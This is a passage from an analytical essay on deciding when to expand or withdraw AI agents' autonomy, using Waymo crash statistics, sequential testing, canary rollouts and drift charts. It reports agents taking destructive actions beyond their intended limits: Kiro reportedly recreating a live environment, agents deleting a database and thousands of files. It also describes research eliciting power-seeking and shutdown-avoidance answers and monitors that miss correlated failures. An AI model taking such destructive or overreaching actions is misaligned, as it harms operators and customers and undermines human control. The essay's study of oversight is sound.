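| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Death | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Too few miles to tell |

Common outcomes can be measured sooner than rare ones. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had already found that Waymo had 85% fewer injury crashes after 7.14 million miles, about three compared with the 20 human drivers would have had. Over that distance, human drivers would have had only one or two crashes with a serious injury, so even a perfect record would not have shown that Waymo had a lower rate of those.

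Over 271.3 million miles, the published rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because the 95% range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below the human figure.

Results from a single city can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. It drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, which puts the upper limit on its true rate of serious crashes at 0.04 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove 8.6 million miles, and the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars have serious crashes more often than human drivers.

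The mileage also doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, that would only just have been enough to show that they match the human rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

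Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer, made this point when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he estimated that the company would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers, and called its statements about saving lives hype. The fleet has since grown far beyond that forecast. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles through March, and Waymo was adding roughly 50 million a quarter. If its cars cause 80% fewer deaths than the national rate, 600 million miles would give it about an 85% chance of showing that they are safer. At the current pace, it would reach 600 million in early 2028. The 11 billion miles in *Driving to Safety* were for showing a much smaller improvement.

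Waymo's comparison with human drivers also relies on incomplete crash reports. Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, while 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for this but has no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are. The trade group NetChoice cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

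These results apply to mapped city streets without appreciable snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. They also combine many versions of the software. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles among them would leave too few for each, and it relies on a separate safety assessment before each release. Koopman's calculation likewise assumes that no update adds a defect. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but the pooled results are weaker evidence about the latest version. If the retailer replaces its agent's model every three months, no version makes more than 60,000 decisions. Even a perfect record would then rule out only failure rates above one in 20,000.

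### Other evidence besides the count

An operator often has reasons to trust an agent besides its clean record. Bayesian statistics combines them with the record by starting from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. A clean record lowers the probability of a common failure much faster than that of a rare one. Suppose the retailer thinks it 90% likely that its agent makes a serious mistake once in a million decisions, and 10% likely that a hidden defect raises the rate to one in 1,000. After 3,000 clean decisions, the probability of the defect falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the suspected defect instead causes a mistake only once in 100,000 decisions, the same record lowers its probability only to 9.8%.

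The prior can also include an earlier version's record at a discount. If the last version made 20,000 clean decisions and the retailer counts each as a tenth of a decision by the new version, the new version starts with 2,000. After it makes 1,000 clean decisions of its own, the limit is 3/3,000 instead of 3/1,000. Two-thirds of that evidence comes from the earlier version, and the retailer would have to justify counting each of those decisions as a tenth. Littlewood and Strigini warned that anyone who ends a short test convinced of very high reliability must have been nearly convinced before it began.

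Precursors, such as near misses and minor failures, are more frequent than the harm an operator wants to prevent. Where there are 70 injuries for every death, a safety researcher collects data on injuries 70 times as fast as data on deaths. Injuries can be used to estimate deaths only if that ratio stays the same, and Waymo's results show that it may not. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, Waymo would have had about ten of them, not three, so an estimate based on injury crashes would have been too high. Such an estimate can also be too low. An agent that checks every amount might make fewer small mistakes than its predecessor and still, once a year, send the same refund to every customer in the queue.

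Precursors are more useful when the operator knows the steps that lead from them to harm. Suppose the refund agent can pay the wrong person only if it selects the wrong account and a later identity check also fails. With 3,000 clean cases, the retailer could show that the agent selects the wrong account less than once in 1,000 times. With 300 planted errors, it could show that the check misses fewer than one in 100. Multiplying these limits suggests that the agent pays the wrong person less than about once in 100,000 decisions, which would take 300,000 clean decisions to show directly. This is Butler and Finelli's redundancy argument, and it fails if the check is more likely to miss errors on the accounts that the agent mixes up. The retailer should therefore test the check on accounts that the agent has actually mixed up.

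A third approach is to test the cases most likely to go wrong. If all serious mistakes occur in refunds to foreign bank accounts, and these are 1% of all refunds, then 3,000 clean foreign refunds put an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 1,000 for foreign refunds and one in 100,000 overall. This smaller sample is enough only if the retailer is right about where serious mistakes occur, and the retailer would still need to test some ordinary refunds to check that.

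Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like these provide evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for new ones to happen. But the sample includes only crashes that people had, many of them presumably through speeding, drink or distraction, so it can't include a crash that only a computer would cause.

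An operator also can't estimate the failure rate for ordinary work from results on hard cases, such as Apollo Research's planted attacks on auto mode, without knowing how often such cases arise.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

All these methods record each test as a pass or a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. They estimate a request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it will produce the behaviour they are looking for, if necessary by running the request many times. A request that got a safe answer in testing may get a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts.

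The worst requests carry most of the risk, and a large deployment will include worse ones than any small test. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and finds that each of the worst 1% has a failure rate of at least 1 in 10,000, while the single worst fails 1 time in 100. The failure rate for the worst request in 1,000 is then the square root of the rate for the worst in 100. If the pattern holds for each further tenfold increase, the developer can predict, without testing either request, that the worst in 10,000 will fail 1 time in 10 and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 3.

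The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow a common pattern known as a Gumbel tail. If ψₙ is the score that one request in n exceeds, then for large n

log(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b

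This is a straight line, with a and b fitted to the ten highest scores in the test, and it is then extended to the size of the deployment.

One test of this forecasting method used Claude models from 2024 and requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Results from 100 to 1,000 requests were used to forecast the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

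Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be dangerous, which is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when each request is very unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts from 1,000 requests were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. These forecasts are crude, but without them, a developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 requests would know only that the failure rate was probably below three in 1,000.

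Another experiment is closer to the work of agents. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical advice. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points where no prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. That was only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. Jones and colleagues note that a model's choices on such questions may not match how it acts when free to do so.

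The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption, and so do users who start giving it new kinds of work. The forecast line depends on only ten points, so a different random sample can move it a lot. The forecast will also miss any rarer kind of failure that begins beyond those points. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of requests, but they haven't checked that.

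Measuring an agent would also take more work. Jones and colleagues could often read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, without generating it. The retailer would have to run its agent in a simulated shop, perhaps 100 times on each of 1,000 cases, and use a program to decide which of the 100,000 runs had gone wrong. For any kind of mistake the program couldn't recognise, such as the one on account 132, the forecast would be zero.

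## Catching a worsening in time and taking autonomy back

The rule of three applies when an operator chooses the number of actions in advance and checks the record once. Noticing when an agent gets worse requires repeated checks, and each one adds another risk of being misled by random variation. The third premise of the argument for staged autonomy is that the operator can catch a worsening and reverse it without excessive loss. Statisticians have good methods for detecting a worsening, but reversing it is harder because some of an agent's actions are permanent.

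### Looking at a record more than once

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if researchers use it once, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows if they repeat the test as data accumulate. Medical researchers met this problem in clinical trials. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Most had no rule for when to stop.

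| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level each look needs to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Looking at one experiment five times gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower than the 23% for five separate experiments because each look reuses the earlier data. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives 19% for five looks, but that is Pocock's figure for ten. The stricter levels in the last column correct for repeated looks, as long as the researchers decide beforehand how many times they will look.

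When a gate has this flaw, the lucky result gives a bad agent more autonomy. Suppose the retailer promotes its refund agent after any clean block of 50 decisions, and the agent gets 5% of decisions wrong, or 1,000 a month against an error budget of 100. The chance that a given block is clean is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. The chance that at least one of 20 blocks is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.077)^20 ≈ 80%

The agent completes 20 blocks in a day and a half. If the retailer instead checks after every decision whether the last 50 were clean, the chance of promotion within the same 1,000 decisions is about 99%. *The Digital Apprentice* therefore uses windows that don't overlap for promotions, and allows rolling windows only for monitoring. Separate blocks lower the chance to 80%, which is still far too high. To bring it down to 5% over 20 blocks, the retailer would have to require 117 clean decisions in each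 block.

Rules that judge an agent on fixed blocks of actions are easy to find. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a design for agents that release software, lets an agent act alone within limits once it has agreed with human approvers 90% of the time over 50 actions. An agent with a true agreement rate of 80% would pass a given block about 5% of the time. If the operator let it try again after each failure, it would have a 39% chance of passing within ten blocks.

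New versions of an agent also increase the number of tests. If an agent keeps proposing changes to itself and the operator tests each at the 5% level, a harmful change will eventually pass. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* spreads a single 5% error allowance over all the candidates. In its worked example, the tests on the first candidate use about three percentage points, and all later candidates share the other two.

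### Tests for continuous checking

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers used for quality control in the Second World War, lets an operator check an agent after every action. The operator chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, then tracks how many times more likely the agent's whole record would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one.

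Suppose the retailer calls an error rate of 0.5% good and 1% bad. Each mistake doubles the ratio, because a bad agent makes mistakes twice as often. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, which lowers it by about half a percent. If the retailer accepts a 5% chance of each kind of wrong verdict, it promotes the agent when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. For n decisions with f mistakes, the boundaries are approximately

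promote when n ≥ 585 + 139 × f

reject when n ≤ 139 × f − 585

An agent with no mistakes passes after 585 decisions, and each mistake raises that number by 139. An agent that makes five mistakes in its first 100 decisions fails. Since the count never restarts, the agent with the 5% error rate has practically no chance of passing. The test takes about 1,700 decisions on average for a good agent and 1,500 for a bad one, while a test of fixed length would need about 3,100 to be as accurate.

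Medical researchers have seldom used Wald's test. The test always ends eventually, but *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* says that it goes on forever when the truth lies between the two rates, and suggests that this may be why it is seldom used. In the refund example, even the error rate that takes longest to test would need fewer than 3,000 decisions on average. A more serious limitation is that the test doesn't reduce the number of decisions needed when failures are rare. Telling a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 takes about 3,270 clean decisions, slightly more than under the rule of three.

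A newer family of methods treats the evidence as winnings from a bet. The retailer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets, decision after decision, that its agent is better than the bad rate. With the rates above, each correct decision multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.99 and each mistake halves it. If the agent is bad, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often the retailer checks. With no mistakes, the stake reaches $20 after 595 decisions.

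*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses such bets to certify multi-agent systems and proves that, with the best choice of bet, the method is the same as Wald's test. In the paper's experiments, the method wrongly certified a bad system at most 4.71% of the time. The decisions need not be independent, but a bad agent's chance of failing must stay at or above the bad rate whatever has happened so far. An agent that fails only when a bank changes its file format breaks that condition, so it could still be certified after a few months without a format change.

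Netflix adopted sequential methods for ordinary canary releases because its developers kept checking results early. Its canary system, Kayenta, used tests designed to be run once, but developers ran them several times per canary, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022). Netflix replaced these tests with confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for one look, whereas a confidence sequence is a range that narrows as data arrive and has a 95% chance of containing the true value the whole time, so developers can stop whenever they like.

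The Netflix method compares whole distributions, not only averages. For example, it measures the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged while making a few viewers wait far longer, which Netflix counts as a serious fault. The canary fails when the ranges for the old and new versions stop overlapping, and passes when they are narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters. Developers therefore know the maximum length of a canary in advance. *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek) provides similar tests for error counts when the underlying rates change over time.

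The retailer could use the same method by removing approvals from 1% of refunds and comparing those refunds with the rest. It too should check more than the average, since many small savings could mask a few enormous overpayments. Researchers have started to use sequential tests with agents, as in *E-valuator* (2025), which applies them to programs that check agents' work. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet used these methods to judge whether there was enough evidence for a governance decision.

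### Charts for drift

A test for deciding whether an agent deserves promotion is a poor alarm afterwards. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, a certificate stays valid even if the imaginary winnings later collapse. This is correct for a claim about the past, but a certificate earned in March is no evidence against a worsening in June. Wald's ratio has a similar weakness if the retailer leaves it running. A month of good work moves the ratio so far from the alarm threshold that, if the error rate then doubled, it would take about 17,000 more decisions to trigger the alarm.

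The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this credit by keeping the score from dropping below zero. In the refund example, each mistake adds 138 points and each correct decision subtracts one. These amounts are the steps of Wald's test in more convenient units. The retailer chooses the score that sets off the alarm.

| Alarm at | False alarms while the error rate stays at 0.5% | Decisions to notice a rise to 1% | Mistakes by then |
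|---|---|---|---|
| 500 points | One every 11 days | About 940 | 9 |
| 1,000 points | One every six months | About 2,200 | 22 |

With the higher setting, the retailer notices within three or four days that the error rate has doubled. If it waited for the monthly error budget to run out, it would notice only after half a month and 100 mistakes.

These figures assume that someone detects and labels each mistake and that the retailer knows the normal rate, but neither is certain with language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested drift alarms on long conversations, in some of which researchers had made performance decline. They developed the rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. A cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of 18 declining conversations with one of the two new models and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught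 11 and 16, but it also went off in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations with no scheduled decline.

In a separate test, quality began to fall at the first turn, so there was no normal period to compare with, and the best alarm detected only 6.7% of the changes. An operator who sets the baseline during an agent's first weeks could likewise treat an agent that is already declining as normal.

Drift can also start outside the agent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users' requests, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, user feedback, and the rules on what it must refuse. It adds that after an alarm, an operator may have to suspend earlier guarantees and rebuild them. So if the retailer demotes an agent after a change in the payment system, the agent shouldn't regain its autonomy based on decisions from before the change. Some changes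 are harmless, though, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points to methods that react only to changes that worsen results.

The retailer might save labour by having a second agent look for mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave pairs of agents 6,000 retail and financial tasks, with the second agent working on what the first handed over. When both ran on the same small model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. When the second agent ran on another company's model, the figure was still 79%. Some of this overlap may come from the handover, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's work harder, but the failures were also strongly linked when the agents never saw each other's output. A monitor that shares the agent's model is therefore likely to miss many of the agent's mistakes.

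### What a small canary saves

Every alarm of this kind detects a problem only after failures occur, so a smaller canary, which seems safer, takes longer to reveal that the agent has got worse. If serious errors rise to one in 1,000 decisions and the agent makes 20 decisions a day, the first such error comes after 50 days on average. At 2,000 decisions a day, it comes after half a day, a hundred times sooner.

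If the alarm goes off at the k-th failure, k failures have happened by then, whatever the exposure. More follow until somebody stops the agent:

expected failures = k + p × r × D

Here p is the failure rate, r is the number of actions a day, and D is the number of days between the k-th failure and the end of the agent's access. D includes the time it takes to notice that failure. For an alarm at the third serious error, the numbers are:

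| Decisions a day | Average time to the third error | Errors by then | Further errors if D is one day | Further errors if D is six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 days | 3 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 15 days | 3 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 1½ days | 3 | 2 | 84 |

A small canary reduces only the last two columns. Web canaries look more protective than this because engineers usually judge them after a set time. The defective web release caused 71 failures in a day as a 1% canary, instead of about 7,100 as a full release. The canary made this difference only because the release ran for a day before anyone acted. If a program had stopped the release at the tenth failure, about ten requests would have failed at either size.

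The retailer can therefore shorten D instead of shrinking the canary. If an audit finds serious errors within a day, running 2,000 decisions a day causes about two more errors than running 20 but reveals the problem months earlier. If errors surface only when customers dispute them six weeks later, a small canary prevents about 83 errors and is well worth the wait, while a short canary would be useless. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) makes this point about prompt changes, whose effects may appear only in complaints weeks later. Its example is Anthropic, which in April 2026 traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. Anthropic had tested at least one of them internally for several weeks without finding a problem, and it has since promised longer observation periods and gradual rollouts.

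A very small canary may also make too few decisions to reach the third serious error that triggers the alarm, even though errors are occurring. If the retailer replaces its agent's model every three months, an agent making 20 decisions a day has only about a 27% chance of reaching that third error before it is replaced.

Undetected failures increase the number of serious errors that occur before an alarm, at every size. If employees notice only a share d of serious errors, about k/d will occur before an alarm that needs k noticed errors goes off. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, an alarm set at three noticed errors would go off after about 22 real ones. The retailer could set k to one, but an agent that makes 2,000 decisions a day and normally makes one serious error in 10,000 would then set off a false alarm every five days on average.

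Some agents do all their damage before anyone can respond. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports that a coding agent erased a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. An operator can't shorten D enough to help in such cases, and giving the agent a smaller share of traffic wouldn't help either.

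### What a demotion can't undo

Like a software rollback, a demotion affects only an agent's future actions. The operator can withdraw the agent's permissions within seconds, and AWS's design does so automatically, but this doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made or its disclosure of a customer's address.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical programs, classifies actions by whether an operator can reverse or correct them afterwards. Clearing a draft is reversible. Sending a wrong notification is compensatable, because a second message can correct it even though the recipient has already read the first. Deleting an archive or settling a payment is irreversible. The design marks irreversible steps on the screen so that a user who presses "undo" doesn't believe that everything has been restored.

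Compensation has to be prepared in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires an inverse for each operation that the system may have to roll back, such as a cancellation for each order. It sorts actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable before the agent runs, and permits the last kind only with explicit authorisation. It also notes that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may disturb what another has built on them. If the refund agent marks an order as returned and a warehouse agent then resells the item, cancelling the refund no longer restores the original situation.

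Few systems can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Many of those 27 restore the agent's own memory or a half-finished task, and even fewer can undo an effect on the outside world.

Blocking an action is more reliable than undoing it, provided the block happens early enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish denying an action before it runs from letting it run and withholding the result. Only denying it beforehand stops an irreversible action, because a control that inspects a tool's output runs after the tool has acted. Yet an operator may see both kinds of control reported as "enforcement enabled".

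The retailer can also make some permanent actions reversible for a while. If it holds each refund for 24 hours and its audits find problems within that time, it can cancel the refunds still in the queue when it demotes the agent. Customers wait a day longer for their money. Delays work for payments and scheduled emails, but not for actions that must happen quickly, such as repairing a failing service.

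### Whether people can take over

Demoting an agent also works only if somebody is ready to take over. An old version of a web service handles traffic as well as ever after a month out of use, but an employee who hasn't judged a refund for six months may have forgotten the rules or missed changes to them. The employee also takes over at a bad time, because the cases that made the agent fail are probably unusual.

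People may not notice when they need to step in. *CRiDiT* (2026) tested a system that tracks how much users trust an AI assistant and compares this with how well the assistant performs. Across 144 recorded steps, users' trust hardly changed when the assistant got worse. One participant without legal training came to trust it more during a legal task, although it hadn't improved. The test was small and measured trust rather than skill, but it suggests that an operator should rely on an alarm rather than on users to detect when the agent is getting worse.

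Taking autonomy back also requires enough staff. If the retailer has kept only one of the four full-time employees it needs to review every refund, demoting the agent leaves about 15,000 refunds a month waiting. The retailer could have staff decide a random 5% of refunds, which would take about 33 hours a month. This would keep them in practice and show how the agent's error rate compares with theirs, but it wouldn't replace the three missing employees. The retailer should hand over no more refunds than its staff could take back at short notice.

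### Amazon's outages

Amazon's experience between late 2025 and early 2026 shows how these difficulties combine, although the company and the press disagree about what happened. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a 13-hour outage in mid-December of a system that shows customers their cloud costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that was normally required. They also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool.

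Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. It also said the claim of a second event affecting its cloud business was entirely false. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Even so, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

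Both accounts describe an agent whose level of autonomy nobody had chosen. If an agent inherits its operator's permissions, an error in those permissions can give it more autonomy without any check. Neither an error budget nor a drift chart would have helped, because the damage came from one decision. Amazon later added a requirement for a second person's approval, which is the kind of control that could have prevented the damage.

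Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim can't be checked from two outages without knowing how many changes people and agents each made. Agents were probably making more changes over time, since the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Outages would then become more frequent even if the tools' failure rate stayed the same.

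The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

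If Amazon's account is right, demotion would have helped little, because the agent had only given advice and a person had acted on it. Giving advice is L1 on Google's scale, the lowest level at which an agent does anything. Handing decisions back to people protects against an agent's errors only if those people check its advice.

Reports of Amazon's response conflict as well. Fortune (2026) reported an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about having more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that requires engineers to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. NDTV's account and Amazon's denial may both be true, if the reset applies to all engineers, whatever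 tools they use.

More review requires more reviewers, but Roytburg points out that Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January. Many of those who left in October were middle managers, so it isn't clear how many could have reviewed code.

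## Whether a record at one level predicts the next

The fourth premise of the argument for staged autonomy is that an agent's record at its current level predicts its behaviour at the next. This is hard to satisfy because a promotion usually changes something that helped to produce the record. Unlike a demotion, a promotion also puts the agent in conditions where nobody has watched it work.

### What the reviewer contributed

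Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and employees catch three quarters of those mistakes. The retailer then pays 0.5% of refunds wrongly, which is 100 a month and exactly what its error budget allows. If it stops reviewing because it stayed within budget, it will pay 400 wrong refunds the next month, even though the agent hasn't changed.

If p is the agent's error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, then

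harm under review = p × (1 − d)

harm without review = p

Removing review therefore multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − d), and the record shows less about the agent when reviewers catch more of its mistakes. If employees caught 95% of the same agent's mistakes, only 0.1% of payments would be wrong before the promotion, but harm would rise twentyfold afterward. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, harm would rise by only 16%.

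The retailer can get closer to p by counting every correctly rejected refund as a mistake by the agent and adding the mistakes that an audit finds among the approved ones. That gives 300 + 100 = 400 mistakes, or 2%. Even this figure may be too low once the agent is promoted, because reviewers also help the agent. In Claude Code, about a third of users' interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. Getting such help early in a task probably prevents later mistakes, and a promoted agent no longer gets it.

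Reviewers can also make things worse. Waymo's taxis can request advice from a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

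If reviewers turn a share h of correct decisions into wrong ones, review reduces harm only when

p × d > (1 − p) × h

Reviewing the refund agent's work does more good than harm as long as employees spoil fewer than about 1.5% of the correct refunds. If the agent improved to one mistake in 1,000 and employees still caught three quarters of its mistakes, that limit would fall to about one correct refund in 1,300. The combined record of agent and reviewer can therefore make the agent look worse or better than it is, and the retailer can't tell which without measuring what share of mistakes employees catch and what share of correct refunds they spoil.

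### Longer runs

A promotion may instead leave the reviewer in place and let the agent work longer between checks. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example in which each step succeeds 95% of the time and a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time.

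| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

An agent that gets 99% of single steps right would fail nearly two thirds of 100-step tasks, so its record on single steps does not show that it is ready for those tasks. This calculation applies only when the steps depend on each other. If the agent processes 100 separate refunds at 99% accuracy, it gets one wrong on average, and the other 99 customers are unaffected.

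The formula underestimates the completion rate if the agent can recover from errors. An agent that notices and corrects four out of five of its errors has an effective failure rate of 0.2% per step, and completes 82% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. The formula also underestimates the completion rate if errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and the tenth is hard, with 90.9%. The average is still 99%, but the agent completes about 81% of all tasks, because most of its errors fall in tasks that it would have failed anyway.

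For a given average error rate, more tasks have no errors when errors bunch together, so the share of tasks that succeed can exceed pⁿ. Alenezi calls pⁿ an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade, but further errors can't spoil a task that one error has already spoiled.

The formula is too optimistic because the success rate per step falls as a run goes on. The agent's working notes fill up, and small flaws stay in its work because no reviewer fixes them. If success per step is 99% for the first 20 steps and 97% after that, the agent completes only 7% of 100-step tasks. An operator who has only run the agent for 20 steps has no data on the remaining 80.

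Testing complete runs avoids the problem with little extra work. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean single steps put the failure rate per step below about one in 1,000. If the steps are independent and later steps are no harder, this implies that fewer than 10% of 100-step tasks fail. Thirty clean runs of 100 steps each also total 3,000 steps and give the same 10% limit without either assumption. The operator still needs the 30 tasks to resemble the ones the agent will meet after promotion.

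### Waymo and school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, with some exceptions for wide or divided roads. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The taxis already had features meant to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the taxis predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting taxi as being in a bus's way and moved it on.

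Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first case it knows of came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled all 3,067 affected cars, which by then had the new software. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, but no collisions.

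According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so no amount of driving on older software could have revealed it. Crash statistics couldn't have revealed it either, because there were no crashes.

The staged rollout of the August release was a better opportunity to catch the problem, but the first case Waymo knows of came after broad deployment, which followed about four weeks later. Cars on the new release may have met few stopped school buses, because the buses appear only at certain hours in term time and the school year was just beginning. Cars can cover many miles on a new release and rarely meet the one situation it handles badly. Waymo could have made up for this with simulated encounters, but only if the tests of a change to the prediction software had included school buses.

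The school district's figures suggest that this account may be incomplete. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* counts cases from the first week of classes in August, a month before the broad deployment. If any of the early cases involved older software, there was another fault that earlier driving could have revealed, and perhaps did without anyone at Waymo noticing. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) shows that media reports prompted the regulator to open its investigation on 17 October.

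The violations continued after the fix. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo in November about 19 cases in Austin. The Austin school district wanted the cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its software fixes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Federal investigators later looked into another case, from 25 March.

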